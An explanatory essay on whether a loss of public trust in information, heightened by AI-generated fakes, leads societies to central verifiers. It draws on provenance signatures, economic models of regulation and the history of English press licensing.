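# Do breakdowns of trust in information lead to centralized verification?

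## What is a breakdown of informational trust, and what counts as a central verifier?

People get most of their beliefs about the wider world from sources such as newspapers, photographs, official figures and friends. Nobody has time to check more than a small part of this information, so people depend on verifiers, which are individuals, bodies or systems whose judgement they accept instead of checking for themselves. Fact-checking charities, courts, press censors and the browser software that marks a site as secure are all verifiers. According to one theory, people who can no longer tell true information from false will hand the checking to a single authority, which then gains epistemic power, the ability to influence what many people believe or accept as evidence. AI has made the theory topical because convincing fake images, audio and video are now cheap to make, and people used to accept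 recordings as evidence on sight.

The British by-election in Makerfield in June 2026 shows the problem on a small scale. A photograph from the campaign appeared to show people with election material for the Reform UK candidate beside a man whose sign said he would rather vote for Jimmy Savile, a notorious sex abuser, than for Labour. Lee Anderson, a Reform member of parliament, posted a second picture in which the man held a banner of the candidate's face. Anderson called the second picture the original and the first "the fake version", and a local party branch warned of "fake malicious AI communications".

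Full Fact's *Row over 'Jimmy Savile' banner images in Makerfield by-election* (2026) reported the reverse. Siwei Lyu, a media forensics specialist at the University at Buffalo, concluded that someone had used AI to replace the banner in Anderson's version, and found no sign of tampering in the first photograph. Full Fact still could not verify the first photograph directly, because the Facebook account it seemed to come from had disappeared and the fact-checkers could not reach anyone in the picture. A public apology from a councillor who appeared in it came closest to settling the question. Anderson's post came down within hours, but many others repeating the claim stayed up.

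Nobody in this affair had the official job of deciding which picture was real. An academic, a charity and an embarrassed participant each supplied part of the answer. Scattered verifiers like these can be enough when there are many witnesses. In August 2024 Donald Trump said that Kamala Harris's campaign had used AI to invent a crowd at a Detroit airport, and Czopek (2024), in *Donald Trump is wrong*, answered with dozens of photographs and videos, reports from local newsrooms and a forensic analysis. Verification is harder when there is only one source. In July 2026, when social media users doubted a photograph of Senator Mitch McConnell, forensic experts told PolitiFact that it showed no signs of AI generation. One of them advised doubters to look for other pictures, but McConnell's office had released only that one. Sometimes there is nothing to examine. Popular AI (2026), in *Macron’s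 AI-fake claims and the crisis of video evidence*, complained that the French president had blamed AI-generated imagery for false stories about riots without identifying the images. Scattered verifiers do well in the Detroit case and badly in the other two, and an authoritative stamp looks most attractive in cases like those two.

### Trust and its breakdown

In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a form of trust as relying on something without stopping to ask whether it will hold. Someone walking on firm ground can think about other things. In a muddy field full of gopher holes, the same person still has to rely on the ground but tests each step. For Nguyen, the walker lacks trust because they test the ground, whether or not it holds. This kind of trust is a disposition, so it comes in degrees and survives occasional doubt.

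Informational trust is this attitude applied to information, meaning people's willingness to rely on information they have not checked themselves. It breaks down when many people lose that willingness toward a whole class of information, such as news photographs or official statistics. One reader's quarrel with one newspaper does not count. During a breakdown, people may still rely on the information uneasily, like the walker, because they have nothing better.

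A breakdown of informational trust is different from believing falsehoods. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) distinguishes two ways a society flooded with synthetic media can fail: credulity, in which people believe convincing fabrications, and cynicism, in which they believe nothing, including true evidence. Only cynicism is a breakdown in the sense used here, because credulous people have too much informational trust. Credulity can still lead to cynicism once people discover how often they were fooled. Cynicism lets a politician caught on camera dismiss the real evidence as fake, a benefit known as the liar's dividend.

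Researchers can measure the two errors separately. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 experimental articles in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of true headlines and of headlines that fact-checkers had found false. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 to 1, people rate true headlines 0.6 on average and false ones 0.3. Their discernment is the difference between these ratings, 0.3. Their error on true headlines is 0.4, because a perfect rating would be 1, and their error on false headlines is 0.3, because a perfect rating would be 0. Subtracting the second error from the first gives their skepticism bias, 0.1. A negative result would mean gullibility.

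In the real data, people could tell true headlines from false ones fairly well, with a large discernment effect of 1.12 standard deviations. When they erred, they leaned toward disbelief, with a small skepticism bias of 0.32. Participants showed a bias of about 0.58 against headlines that favored the other side, but no reliable bias in either direction on headlines that favored their own. A public whose distrust is partisan may want two verifiers rather than one.

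These were mostly online experiments with headlines that someone had already been able to check, and only 2% of the participants came from Africa. People seem to be worse at judging images. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) describes a test in which one group correctly identified 58% of the AI-generated images among everyday pictures, and another identified 40% among pictures of special scenarios. Confidence fell as pictures circulated. Participants were somewhat or very certain of 52% of their answers about original files, 38% about files transmitted online and 23% about copies digitized a second time. When asked which way they leaned if they could not decide, 70% of the everyday group and 89% of the special-scenario group chose "AI-generated".

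The special-scenario group said it was more suspicious, yet it judged most of the fake images to be real. People's accounts of what they do when unsure are weak evidence of how they judge an actual picture, and the same person can believe a particular image while distrusting images in general. This matters for the theory about central authorities, which usually doesn't separate a lack of skill in telling true from false from an attitude of refusing to believe. The headline experiments found the attitude without much of the lack of skill, while the image test found both.

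### Origin, accuracy and permission

"Verification" covers at least three jobs, and they confer very different amounts of power.

A verifier of origin establishes where a file came from and whether anyone has altered it. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for recording the history of digital files. It acknowledges in its explainer that provenance information alone cannot show whether content is true, accurate or factual. A perfect record of the Makerfield photograph could have shown that a particular phone took it on a particular day and that nobody had edited it since, but not whether the councillors had read the sign.

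A verifier of accuracy rules on the claim itself, as PolitiFact did when it rated Trump's statement about the crowd "Pants on Fire". This takes judgement about evidence and context, which leaves more room for bias and gives the verifier more influence. But the claim remains in circulation next to the ruling, so anyone who thinks the fact-checker is wrong can read both and say so.

A licensor of publication decides what may appear at all. Its mistakes are the hardest to discover, because the public never sees the material that would reveal them. A licensor also doesn't need a reputation for being right, as long as it can enforce its decisions.

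The boundaries can move. For example, if the large platforms refused to carry any photograph without a recognized record of origin, the bodies that issue those records would in effect license publication, without ever judging whether a picture was true. C2PA says it does not intend to create a two-tier system in which people universally trust unsigned media less, but it answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust such media.

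### How central is a verifier?

A central verifier is one that most people must use, with few or no rivals to turn to. Centralization is a matter of degree, and the most useful account of it comes from internet engineering. Nottingham, in *Centralization, Decentralization, and Internet Standards*, applies the word to any situation in which one entity, or a small group of them, has exclusive power to observe, capture, control or extract rent from a function of the internet. Nottingham's discussion suggests four measures for verifiers:

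- how many verifiers exist
- whether law, contract or software makes it compulsory to use one
- whether users can leave for another at a bearable cost
- who can withdraw approval after someone has granted it

The number of verifiers can be a misleading measure of centralization. Email has many providers, and the protocol lets anybody run a mail server. Yet when a large provider decides that mail from a small one is unwanted, the small provider's users can no longer reach a large share of email users, and Nottingham notes that they have little recourse. The power to withdraw approval is therefore much more centralized than the number of providers suggests. The reverse can also happen. A town with one respected newspaper has a single verifier of local news, but nobody has to read it, and a rival can open.

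How easily people can leave a verifier matters most when it fails or misbehaves. Nottingham makes this point about cloud computing, where an outage at one company does less lasting harm if customers can switch to another or use two at once. Likewise, a corrupt verifier keeps its public and its power unless the people who rely on it can leave.

All four measures apply whether or not the verifier belongs to a state. Nottingham's "entity" may be a person, a group or a corporation. A company whose software is on most phones could control which photographs carry a mark of authenticity as thoroughly as any ministry, perhaps with fewer avenues of appeal. Nottingham also warns that states with authority over a company can use its position for coercion, so a government may be able to use a private chokepoint instead of building its own.

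Centralization can be useful. Some functions need a single source of truth, such as the internet's naming system, which works because the same name leads to the same place for everyone. Centralization can also let the public focus its limited attention on one overseer instead of dozens. Nottingham finds it most worrying where few people think it necessary or beneficial, where it lacks checks and balances, and where those it favors are hard to displace. Efforts to break up centralization often just move it, for example from the machines to the committee that writes their rules.

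### Three claims

The theory bundles together three claims that can be true or false separately.

The demand claim holds that distrust produces verification institutions. Long periods of deep distrust would count against it if no new verifiers arose, or if people ignored the existing ones and either relied on friends or their faction or became indifferent. Verifiers that arose while trust was still high would also count against it, because something else must have caused them, such as commercial advantage or a ruler's wish to censor.

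The centralization claim is that when distrust produces institutions, they are central ones. The claim fails if many verifiers persist side by side, using them stays voluntary, and users can and do switch between them. A brief monopoly followed by competition would also count against it.

The capture claim is that central verifiers come to serve a government, company or faction instead of the people who rely on them. A central verifier that repeatedly ruled against whoever funded or appointed it, over decades and on matters that harmed their interests, would be strong evidence against this claim. Central verifiers should be compared with small ones, since a newsletter can be captured as easily as a ministry. If capture is equally common among both, centralization makes it more consequential but does not cause it.

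Because the claims form a chain, the full sequence is less likely than any single step. As an illustration, if each step followed from the one before in 70% of cases, distrust would end in political control in about a third of cases (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). Someone can therefore find every step plausible and still be wrong to expect political control.

Distrust can also come before a central verifier without being the original cause of it. Pfänder and Altay point to populist leaders who attack the credibility of the news media, and to research in which flooding people with false information made them more skeptical of news. A government that wants to control verification may therefore stir up distrust first and then cite it as a reason for a central verifier. Distrust, a central verifier and political control would then appear in the expected order, but the government's wish for control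 would have caused all three.

### Signatures, certificates and trust lists

Much of the argument about verifying digital media depends on a few mechanisms. Suppose, for example, that a newspaper photographer had taken the Makerfield picture with a camera that signs its files.

The camera holds two linked numbers, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. When the shutter closes, the camera computes a hash, a short string derived from the file that would change if a single pixel did. It then uses the private key to create a digital signature from the hash and a record of the time and device. A reader's software recomputes the hash and tests the signature with the public key. The *digital signature* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says that a sound signature provides evidence of where the data came from, evidence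 that they are intact, and protection against the signer later denying having signed. Anderson's version would have failed the test if it had carried the original's signature, because the new banner changed the pixels.

The signature alone shows only that the holder of some key signed the file, and a forger can make a pair of keys in seconds. A certificate links the key to its owner. NIST defines it as a set of data that identifies the owner of a key pair, contains the public key and is signed by a trusted party, the certificate authority. In C2PA's system, the certificate normally identifies the device or program that made the record. C2PA's security guidance bases trust decisions on this "claim generator", so a valid signature may identify the camera without identifying the photographer.

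A forger could also set up a certificate authority, so someone has to maintain a trust list of the authorities that the reader's software accepts. If the camera's certificate does not lead back to one of them, the software reports an unrecognized signer, even if the signature is mathematically valid. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, which publishes open-source tools for the C2PA standard, early adopters used an interim list until January 1, 2026, when it closed to new certificates and C2PA's official lists replaced it. Developers of verification software can still use the interim list, though the initiative encourages them to switch. A camera maker that joins now has to satisfy those who maintain the official lists.

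The last piece is revocation, which lets the certificate authority declare a certificate invalid before it expires, for example if a thief copies the camera's private key. Software that checks the certificate's status will then stop accepting new signatures made with that key. Pictures signed earlier may still be accepted if a trusted timestamp proves they were signed before the revocation. The authority could also revoke the certificate of a photographer whose pictures had displeased a government minister. Readers would see the same warning in both cases and would need another source to learn the reason.

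## Why would distrust create demand for a central verifier?

### Sharing the cost of checking

Checking takes time, and people waste much of it when they all check the same things. Suppose 1,000 readers each want to check the same 100 sources. Working separately, they would make 100,000 checks, while a single verifier they all relied on would need to make only 100.

While trust in information is high, readers see no need for the 100,000 checks, so nobody makes them. When readers distrust information, each must check it themselves, go without it, or share a verifier with others.

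In *Financial Intermediation as Delegated Monitoring* (1996), the economist Douglas Diamond describes a similar choice in lending. He imagines 10,000 investors who each put $100 into a $1 million loan. Monitoring the borrower's business costs $200, so if every investor did it, the total would be $2 million, twice the size of the loan. If nobody did, the investors would have to threaten to shut the business down whenever it paid too little. That threat wastes $200,000 on average, because it sometimes destroys a firm that could not pay. A single monitor acting for everyone costs $200 plus a "delegation cost", which arises because the investors cannot see whether the monitor has done the work. Delegating makes sense if these costs total less than $200,000.

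A bank can keep its delegation cost low by promising depositors a fixed sum and spreading its loans widely. Depositors can see whether it pays, and the spread of loans means it rarely fails through bad luck alone. Readers of a fact-checker have no such test because a false ruling may never come to light, so a verifier of information is probably harder to keep honest than a bank.

This arithmetic gives people a good reason to want verifiers but only a weak reason to want a single one. Ten rivals that each checked all 100 sources would make 1,000 checks in total, which removes 99% of the original work. Merging the ten would save another 900 checks, less than one per reader. Competition among verifiers is a stronger push toward a single one. A verifier with 900 readers makes about 0.11 checks per reader, while a rival with 100 readers has to make the same 100 checks, or one per reader. The larger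 verifier can therefore charge less, and the smaller one may close even if its readers liked it better.

### From personal to institutional trust

In a small community, people can often do without professional verifiers because they know whom they are dealing with. The sociologist Lynne Zucker argued in 1986 that Americans lost much of this personal trust between 1840 and 1920 and that institutions took its place. Shapiro (1987), in *The Social Control of Impersonal Trust*, lists the disruptions Zucker examined. Immigration and internal migration brought together people with different customs. More trade crossed group boundaries and long distances. Firms grew, failed and changed so quickly that past dealings with them became a poor guide to future ones. These disruptions weakened what Zucker called "process-based" trust, which builds up through repeated dealings.

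Formal substitutes took its place, including rules of procedure, specialist inspectors and a market in producing trust. Some were quite local. Shapiro recalls the sociologist Max Weber's description of American Protestant sects, which investigated a candidate's moral worth, put the candidate on probation and then voted. A membership certificate got its holder credit everywhere, even from strangers outside the sect. Each congregation was in effect a local verifier of character for people across the country.

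Zucker's history therefore supports the demand claim more than the centralization claim. It also covers only one country, where migration, industrialization and the growth of government happened at once, so the timing alone cannot show that distrust was the cause. The public also did not accept every institution it was offered. Shapiro cites a Massachusetts company that managed money in trust and sold life insurance, which many Americans regarded as a hazardous business. In 1823 the company took in almost $70,000 for its trust business and $696 for life insurance.

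*Social Construction of Trust to Protect Ideas and Data in Space Science and Geophysics*, a later study by Zucker and Darby, tested the idea on a much smaller scale, using many interviews about scientific collaborations. Teams with a greater demand for trust built more new structures to produce it, and teams that started with more sources of trust built fewer. If societies behave in the same way, a country with respected courts and newspapers may get through a wave of distrust without creating a new verifier.

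A substitute for personal trust works only if people believe in it. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist James Coleman (1982) gives the example of a Norwegian shipowner whose ship was being held by an Amsterdam shipyard until it received £200,000 in cash. The shipowner telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, which asked a bank in Amsterdam to pay, and it did so within minutes. The Amsterdam bank would not have trusted the shipowner, but it trusted Hambros. Coleman concludes that a specialist go-between needs a great deal of information about the people it vouches for and a very high reputation among those who rely on its word.

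Coleman treats trust as a bet that is worth making when the odds of being right are greater than the possible loss divided by the possible gain. If believing a false report harms a reader three times as much as believing a true one helps, the reader needs odds better than three to one, or more than a 75% chance that the report is true. If fakes cut the share of accurate reports from 90% to 60%, a sensible reader stops relying on them. A verifier whose approved reports are right 90% of the time can give the reader reason to rely on those reports, but only if the reader believes the 90% figure.

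Distrustful people often want more government, and some economists have tried to explain why. This is puzzling because a general loss of trust can extend to the government, and a public that distrusts the government seems unlikely to ask it to check information. Coleman's data show such a loss in the United States from 1966 to about 1976, when pollsters asked how much confidence people had in those running nine kinds of institution. The share with "a great deal" fell for seven of the nine, including Congress, the executive branch, medicine and major companies. It rose for television news and stayed roughly level for the press.

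### Why people want regulation from a government they know is corrupt

*Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) models a society in which officials may decide who can open a business. Parents teach their children to be either civic, which means tolerant and respectful toward people outside the family, or uncivic. Anyone who later starts a business produces between 0 and 1 units of value, with every amount equally likely. An uncivic entrepreneur also does society *e* units of damage, for example through pollution or shoddy goods. Because *e* is greater than 1, every uncivic business does more harm than good. Civic entrepreneurs do no damage and are very slightly more productive.

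Next, everyone votes on whether businesses should need official permission to open. The officials come from the same population and are no more honest than everyone else. They cannot tell civic applicants from uncivic ones, so a civic official, fearing the damage, turns everyone away. An uncivic official sells permission for a bribe. Civic applicants refuse to pay, and uncivic ones pay if the business will earn more than the bribe. The most profitable bribe is 1/2, which half of the uncivic applicants will pay.

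Let *α* be the civic share of the population. If we ignore the tiny productivity bonus, the net value of all businesses is:

- without regulation: 1/2 − (1 − *α*)*e*
- with regulation: (1 − *α*)²/2 × (3/4 − *e*)

The squared term is there because, under regulation, a business opens only when an uncivic applicant meets an uncivic official.

Suppose *e* is 2. If 90% of people are civic, open entry is worth 0.3 and regulation is worth slightly less than zero, so people vote against regulation. If only half are civic, open entry is worth −0.5 and regulation about −0.16, so they vote for regulation. The majority favors regulation when fewer than about 73% of people are civic.

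Each result then sustains itself. Without regulation, civic people do slightly better, so parents raise civic children and the country still has no need for regulation. With regulation, only uncivic people can open businesses or collect bribes, so parents who expect a corrupt society raise uncivic children. The model therefore has two stable equilibria. In one, everyone is civic and anyone can open a business freely. In the other, everyone is uncivic and officials control who can open one.

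When nobody is civic and *e* is 2, open entry is worth −1.5, corrupt regulation −0.625 and a complete ban on private business zero. Corrupt regulation is better than open entry because the bribes officials demand keep out half of the harmful businesses. Citizens who understand this therefore prefer corrupt regulation to none, and would like even stricter control.

The same argument could apply to information, with publishers in place of businesses and falsehoods in place of pollution. A public that believes most publishers lie might then vote for a licensor it knows to be corrupt. However, the model probably makes this choice look better than it would be. Its corrupt officials want only money and will sell permission to anyone who can pay. An official who licensed news would also have a reason to reject publishers who report on bribery, and the model doesn't account for that harm. It also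 treats a complete ban as harmless because people can always do routine work instead. People without independent news have no similar substitute when they need to judge their government.

### What the surveys found

Countries with more distrust tend to have more regulation. Aghion and colleagues used the World Values Survey to find the share of people in up to 57 countries who said that one can't be too careful in dealing with others. They compared this share with the number of legal steps needed to open a business. Distrust accounted for 32% of the variation between countries in the number of steps, and 11% of the variation in the strictness of employment law. After adjustment for income, education and population, a country with ten percentage points more distrust had about 15% more steps. Among poor countries, distrust and regulation were not related in this way.

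Evidence about what people want bears more directly on the demand claim. When Aghion and colleagues compared people within the same country, those who distrusted others supported government responsibility more, but only by 0.16 points on a ten-point scale. Distrust of civil servants made no clear difference. In a 2006 survey of post-communist countries, people who distrusted others were 4 percentage points more likely to prefer a planned economy to a market one. People who distrusted the government were also 3 points more likely to prefer planning, though one might expect the opposite. This fits the model's paradox well, but a 3-point difference is far from showing widespread demand for control.

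Aghion and colleagues used the end of communism to study the reverse effect, of regulation on trust. In their model, when a low-trust society suddenly lifts its controls, corruption rises, people want the controls back, and trust falls further. They compared surveys from around 1990 and 2000 in the post-communist countries and in the OECD, a group of mostly rich market economies. The share of people who thought that taking a bribe could be justified rose 7.7 percentage points more in the post-communist countries than in the OECD. Hostility to competition also rose more there, by about half a point on a ten-point scale, and distrust of civil servants rose about 12.5 percentage points more.

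Aghion and colleagues conclude that the evidence confirms all their model's predictions about the transition from communism, but the results for trust are weaker. Distrust of other people, the theory's central measure, rose only 2.5 points more in the post-communist countries than in the OECD, a difference that could easily be chance. The difference for distrust of companies could also easily be chance. The results for young people fit the theory better. Relative to people over 65, distrust among those aged 16 to 24 rose 6.2 points more in the post-communist countries than in the OECD.

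This evidence doesn't prove that distrust causes regulation, as Aghion and colleagues acknowledge. A cleaner test would need something that affected regulation only by changing distrust, and they could not find a convincing candidate. Even colonial legal systems, an obvious option, may not qualify, because the colonizers may have brought their attitudes along with their laws. In the post-communist countries, the transition itself explained the new attitudes to regulation better than changes in unemployment, growth and inequality did. But whole political systems collapsed in that decade, and other changes that came with the collapse could also explain those attitudes.

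### Disorder against abuse

Voters in this model can choose only between regulation and no regulation, so it cannot show whether distrustful people would prefer a central verifier to several smaller ones. In *The new comparative economics*, Djankov, Glaeser and colleagues (2003) consider four ways to control business, in order of increasing state power: market discipline, private lawsuits, regulation and state ownership. As the state's power increases, losses from disorder, such as fraud and theft by private people, fall, while losses from what they call dictatorship, the abuse of power by the state and its agents, rise. The most efficient arrangement has the smallest total loss.

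The table below applies the same reasoning to ways of verifying information, using invented numbers. It replaces the lawsuits in Djankov and colleagues' comparison with private certifiers, such as competing fact-checkers or rating firms. Disorder means the harm from fakes and lies, and abuse means the harm a verifier does by misusing its position.

| Arrangement | Disorder | Abuse | Total | Total if disorder doubles | Total if both double |
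|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation alone | 50 | 5 | 55 | 105 | 110 |
| Private certifiers | 30 | 12 | **42** | 72 | **84** |
| Regulator | 15 | 30 | 45 | **60** | 90 |
| State monopoly | 5 | 60 | 65 | 70 | 130 |

Private certifiers are best at the start, with a total loss of 42. If convincing fakes double the losses from disorder, the regulator becomes the best choice, with a total loss of 60. An increase of just over 20% is enough to put the regulator ahead. The state monopoly overtakes the regulator only when losses from disorder more than triple.

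If the losses from abuse double as well, private certifiers are best again, at 84. A single event can easily raise both kinds of loss. A war, for example, makes false rumors more dangerous and gives the government more to hide. A crisis of trust is therefore a reason to want a central verifier only if the danger from fakes has grown faster than the danger from the verifier.

Djankov and colleagues also suggest that centralizing is worth the risk when powerful private interests can bully or bribe the smaller verifiers. Their first example is from the 12th and 13th centuries, when England left fact-finding to local juries and France gave it to judges employed by the state. On their account, French local notables were strong enough to subvert any local court, so central control was the lesser evil, while England was more peaceful and could rely on juries. They explain American regulation in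 the same way. Before 1900 Americans settled most important commercial disputes through private lawsuits, but railroads and other large firms could hire better lawyers than their victims and bribe judges. Between 1887 and 1917 state and federal agencies took over control of railroad prices, food and drug safety, and much else.

The American case falls within the period Zucker studied, so some of the institutions that replaced personal trust were central. But both explanations assume that the country chose the efficient arrangement, which the history should help establish. Djankov and colleagues acknowledge another possibility, that politicians choose institutions to stay in power and get rich.

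Djankov and colleagues expect state intervention to do less damage where the government is open and the press is free. A railroad regulator has little influence over the press that reports on it, but a news regulator can weaken the newspapers that would expose its abuses. The figure in the abuse column should therefore probably be higher for a news regulator than for regulators in most other industries.

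### Who guards the guardians?

When people who distrust many sources let someone else do the checking, they come to depend on that one checker. Shapiro studies people who rely on strangers they cannot instruct, observe or punish. Societies protect them with auditors, inspectors, licensing boards and insurers. But the public cannot observe or judge these guardians either. The guardians too can lie, take bribes or do the job badly, so someone has to watch them, and someone else has to watch those watchers. Shapiro's answer to the question of who guards the guardians is "Trust does."

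The guardian's source of income is often the weak point. A single client may provide half or more of an accounting firm's revenue, so an honest but damaging report can put the firm out of business. This dependence can affect the judgement of even honest accountants. Competition doesn't solve the problem and may make it worse, because when companies choose and pay their own inspectors, the inspectors have a reason to compete by being lenient. Having several private certifiers is therefore a safeguard only if the people who rely on the certifiers choose them. Shapiro gives the example of one bond-rating firm that charged investors instead of the bond issuers.

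A trusted seal of approval also attracts fraud. Shapiro describes securities swindlers who told investors that an insurance company would protect their money. The swindlers often ran the insurer themselves, and it had no assets, but its name was reassuring and its logo resembled that of the federal agency that insures bank deposits. Even cautious investors fell for this because they had stopped examining the investment and looked for the guarantee instead. If people likewise stop checking information themselves, a corrupt or counterfeit verifier can mislead them more thoroughly than the original sources could.

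Tighter rules for the guardians also have a drawback, because they can limit bias by limiting how the guardians use their knowledge. Shapiro quotes journalists who complained that news-reporting conventions did not let them contradict, in their own voice, a statement they knew to be false, so they could only find someone else to contradict it. A verifier under strict procedures would face the same problem, and one with wide discretion would be harder to hold to account.

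In Shapiro's main example, the American stock market of the 1980s, distrust produced layers of overlapping guardians, several of them private. A final authority above all the other watchers would have supported the centralization claim. Instead, boards of directors, self-regulating exchanges, outside auditors, state and federal regulators, lawyers eager to sue and an insurance fund all watched the same transactions for different reasons. If one failed, another might catch the fraud, although Shapiro warns that the failure of one can also bring down others that depend on it. Shapiro presents the article as a broad sketch, and it does not explain why people abuse trust so seldom when they have so many opportunities.

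### Fragmentation as the alternative

Distrust might instead lead people to rely on many different sources, each accountable only to its own followers. Shapiro notes that when people can choose, they prefer to deal with relatives, neighbors, members of their own group and others they have dealt with before. In the America that Zucker described, distance and migration made this difficult, so strangers had to find a common guarantee. Distance is less of an obstacle to getting news from familiar people. Someone who distrusts the newspapers can rely on a friend, a preacher or a favorite commentator hundreds of miles away.

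Coleman's rule for bets shows how a public could split over which sources to trust. Suppose everyone relies on a report only if they think it has at least a 75% chance of being right. Half of the people believe the official verifier is right 90% of the time, and the other half believe it is right 50% of the time. These doubters will not rely on the verifier, but they will rely on a commentator on their own side if they think the commentator is right 80% of the time. Both halves are following the same rule, and more evidence from the verifier will not persuade the doubters, because they don't trust the source.

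Demand for a central verifier therefore depends heavily on whom people distrust. Aghion and colleagues measured distrust of people in general, which could make an outside regulator attractive to everyone. People whose distrust is partisan, as it was in the headline experiments, will ask which side controls any shared verifier.

Verifiers can be captured in a fragmented public too. A commentator whose followers all belong to one faction will lose them by ruling against it, much as an accountant loses a client by reporting its fraud. The commentator therefore does what the faction wants without being bribed or threatened.

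People have a stronger reason to agree on one verifier when they need the same answer as everyone else. A banknote, for example, is useful only if the next shop will accept it. People also have a reason to seek an accurate verifier, though not necessarily a single one, when a mistake hurts the person who makes it, as with medicine. Many political beliefs meet neither condition. Two neighbors can disagree for years about whether a campaign photograph was genuine, and being wrong does little harm to either of them. Demand for a central verifier should therefore be weaker for political news than for money or drugs, even when distrust is just as deep.

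Fragmentation and a central verifier can also exist together, because a law can impose a verifier on people who would not have chosen it. A bare majority could vote for a news regulator while everyone else kept relying on their own commentators, or a government could create one that hardly anybody wanted. A central verifier set up after a period of distrust is therefore weak evidence of public demand, unless there are also signs that people asked for it or used it voluntarily.

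## Which past breakdowns ended in a central verifier?

Between 1557 and 1695 the English Crown and Parliament put printing under the control of one London company and a few officials. The US government took over paper money in the 1860s and gained a veto over new medicines in 1938. Before each change, people had good reason to doubt what they read, the money they used or the medicines they took. These cases can show who wanted the new authority and whether distrust was the reason, but not how often distrust leads to central control, because all three ended in it.

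### English books that readers could not trust

Readers of early printed books could not assume that the words were the author's. The historian Adrian Johns, in *Ten Things You Didn't Know about Your Books*, describes printers as craftsmen who felt free to interpret a manuscript instead of copying it letter by letter. An author who wanted a faithful text had to supervise the printing in person. In 1631 even the king's own Bible printer left "not" out of the seventh commandment, so that it read "Thou shalt commit adultery."

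Unauthorized copying made the problem worse. By about 1525, according to Johns, pirates were producing Martin Luther's German Bible at ninety times the rate of Luther's own printers. Johns concludes that piracy made any book hard to trust.

Neville (2021), in *Authorship, Book History, and the Effects of Artifacts*, tells the story of Leonhart Fuchs, a German physician who published a large illustrated book about plants in 1542. An imperial decree forbade anyone to copy it, but the Frankfurt printer Christian Egenolff copied its pictures for a book published in 1543. Fuchs had already complained that Egenolff's books used the same woodcut for two different species, a serious fault when people used such books to find medicines. The two men attacked each other in pamphlets until 1545, when Egenolff's agents bought every copy of Fuchs's latest pamphlet that its publisher had for sale at the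 Frankfurt book fair. No copy of that edition survives, and Fuchs had to find another publisher to reprint it.

Readers protected themselves mainly by judging people. In *The Nature of the Book*, as Neville summarizes it, Johns argues that a wary reader asked who had printed and sold a book, and gave it "credit" according to those people's character. The Royal Society, London's club of natural philosophers, built up its own credit. It ran a journal from 1665 and relied on the word of gentlemen who had witnessed its experiments. Johns told Times Higher Education that natural philosophers "had to do something to tame" a printing trade full of errors. They responded by creating a new private verifier that nobody was required to use.

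Some readers looked for an official mark instead. *The Stationers' Company and Constraints on English Printing* (Neville, 2021) reports that by 1538 up to 40% of the books printed in England claimed the king's privilege. The privilege was only a temporary monopoly on printing a title. But when a vicar accused some Essex Lutherans in 1534 of reading improper books, they answered that the privilege meant the Crown recommended the books. In 1538 Henry VIII had to issue a proclamation making printers add Latin words that limited the privilege to the printing. The Lutherans had mistaken a right to print a book for approval of its contents, much as people today might mistake a provenance record for proof that a picture is true.

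### The charter of 1557

The Stationers' Company was a London guild of booksellers, bookbinders and illustrators, founded in 1403, decades before printing reached Europe. In 1557 Queen Mary I gave it a royal charter, after which only its members and people with a royal patent could print for sale in England. *The Stationers' Company and the Printers of London, 1501–1557* (2013) points out that the charter was the first official document to give the company any authority over printed books.

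Deazley (2008), in *Commentary on the Stationers' Royal Charter 1557*, explains how the company used its new power. A member who wanted to print a work got a license from the wardens and entered it in a register, which gave the member the sole right to print that work. The company's own court could fine anyone who ignored the rules, and in December 1557 it fined the printer Robert Caley four shillings for printing a book without a license.

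Historians disagree about why Mary granted the charter. Some take its preamble about "seditious and heretical books" literally, and think the stationers agreed to police the press in return for a monopoly. Others think the charter was an ordinary trade privilege, like those of many London guilds, and that the preamble was just fashionable language.

Deazley's evidence mostly favors the second group. The guild first asked for a charter in 1542, under a different monarch, so the idea did not start with Mary. A year after granting it, Mary still needed a new proclamation against heretical books. Elizabeth I, a Protestant, then confirmed the charter in almost the same words, including its commitment to Catholic doctrine. She would hardly have done so if the charter had been a weapon against Protestant books. Between 1557 and 1571, the company's register recorded only about 50 licenses from church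 or state officials among some 1,600 entries. Elizabeth's government relied much more on treason laws and proclamations against particular works.

Official control tightened later. The share of register entries with church approval rose from 3% in the 1560s to 42% in the 1580s, when Star Chamber, a royal court, issued a strict decree on printing. The company therefore became more useful to censors, whatever Mary's motive had been.

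Neither explanation has much to do with readers who doubted their books. An entry in the register settled which stationer owned a work, but the stationer could still print it badly. Neville also points out that most of Johns's evidence about suspicious readers comes from the later 17th century, a hundred years after the charter, and does not explain how the trade worked before 1557. In those years thousands of people bought small, anonymous books about plants, though no company vouched for them. Neville also thinks Johns uses the word "piracy" so broadly that ordinary reprinting looks like a crisis.

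### The Licensing Act of 1662

England's last licensing system came after the civil wars of the 1640s and the execution of Charles I. Charles II returned to the throne in 1660 and soon wanted to control the press. *Commentary on the Licensing Act 1662* (Deazley, 2008) reports that while the bill was in committee, a minister told the House of Commons that the king blamed the "exorbitant Liberty of the Press" for much of the recent rebellion. The bill became law nine days later. In substance, it restored a Star Chamber decree of 1637 with milder penalties.

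The *Licensing of the Press Act 1662* divided books among licensers by subject. Senior judges approved law books, the secretaries of state approved history and politics, and the Earl Marshal approved heraldry. The Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London approved almost everything else, including medicine and philosophy, though the universities could license books printed within their own limits.

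A publisher gave the licenser a manuscript. The licenser kept a copy to catch any later changes to the text, and signed a statement that the book contained nothing against Christian faith, the Church of England, the government or good manners. The printer had to put this statement at the front of the book with the licenser's name. The statement's standard wording did not mention accuracy, although a licenser could add whatever the subject seemed to require. The publisher also had to enter the book in the Stationers' register, and the printer had to put their own name on the book.

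The rest of the Act made the rules hard to escape. It reduced the number of master printers to 20, besides the king's and the universities' printers, and most of them could keep only two presses. Each had to post a £300 bond not to print anything unlicensed. Searchers with a constable could enter any house or shop in the trade where they suspected illegal printing. A first offense barred a printer from the trade for three years, and a second barred the printer for life. Everyone had to use the same few verifiers, and a writer they refused had no lawful alternative.

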